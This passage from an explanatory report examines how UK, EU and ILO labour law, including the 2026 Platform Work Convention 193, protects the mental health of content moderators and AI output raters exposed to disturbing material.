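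The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also covers testers who are employees. It requires British employers to protect their staff's health, including their mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable.

### General duties on psychosocial risk

Psychosocial risks are features of work that can harm mental health, such as time pressure, isolation or repeated exposure to traumatic material. In the EU, Article 5 of the Framework Directive on safety and health requires employers to protect workers "in every aspect related to the work". The article does not mention mental health, but EU-OSHA says the duty covers it. Employers of moderators therefore have to assess and reduce these risks, whether or not the work involves AI.

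The law is broad enough to cover fatigue and overload in people who supervise AI, but it sets no hourly limit on disturbing content and no accuracy standard. It might help oversight indirectly, for instance if an employer slows the pace of work to reduce stress.

EU workplace safety law generally does not cover the self-employed, and much online review work is freelance. EU-OSHA's *Occupational safety and health risks of online content review work* (2022) found that platforms dealt with the risks of this work in a limited way or not at all.

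The newer Platform Work Directive covers part of this gap. Platforms that manage people with automated systems must evaluate the risks those systems pose to workers' safety and health, including psychosocial risks. This duty applies only to platform workers who have, or are legally presumed to have, an employment relationship. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

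The directive also restricts automated systems that process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, even if that person is self-employed. A platform might therefore be unable to use software that infers from a rater's typing that they are upset. It's less clear whether fatigue counts as a psychological state. Planted errors would probably be easier to justify, since they record whether a reviewer catches a fault, not how they feel.

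EU-OSHA recommends that employers assess exposed workers with established mental health questionnaires, limit their time on toxic content and give them compulsory breaks. It also says they should prevent workers from bypassing these protections to earn more or work faster. Paying by the hour instead of by the item would remove much of the incentive to bypass them.

EU-OSHA also thinks it reasonable to assume that the EU's directive on corporate due diligence applies when large companies are involved. The directive requires companies to look for harm in their supply chains, so it could reach moderation contractors outside Europe. Companies do not have to comply with it yet.

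### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), known as Convention 193. It is the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig workers, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026).

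ILO Convention No 193 covers both employees and self-employed people, working in person or online, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses. A self-employed rater could therefore gain protections that EU safety law generally reserves for employees. But *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, notes that some provisions let countries adapt the protections to a worker's employment status.

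Countries that ratify the platform-work treaty must require measures to prevent work-related injuries and diseases, and appropriate information and training for platform workers, according to EZA, a European network of workers' organisations. The treaty's rules on automated systems call for transparency and human oversight when software affects people's access to work or their working conditions. This oversight requirement protects workers from the software but doesn't set standards for the raters and labellers who check an AI system's output.

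The convention binds only countries that ratify it. They must then put its rules into their own law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*). ILO conventions usually take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one could not apply anywhere before mid-2027.

Even then, it may do little for many of the people who see the worst material. The labellers in Nairobi were Sama employees who worked in its offices and did not find their tasks through a digital labour platform. Workers like them would still depend mainly on national labour law and on the terms technology companies set for their contractors.
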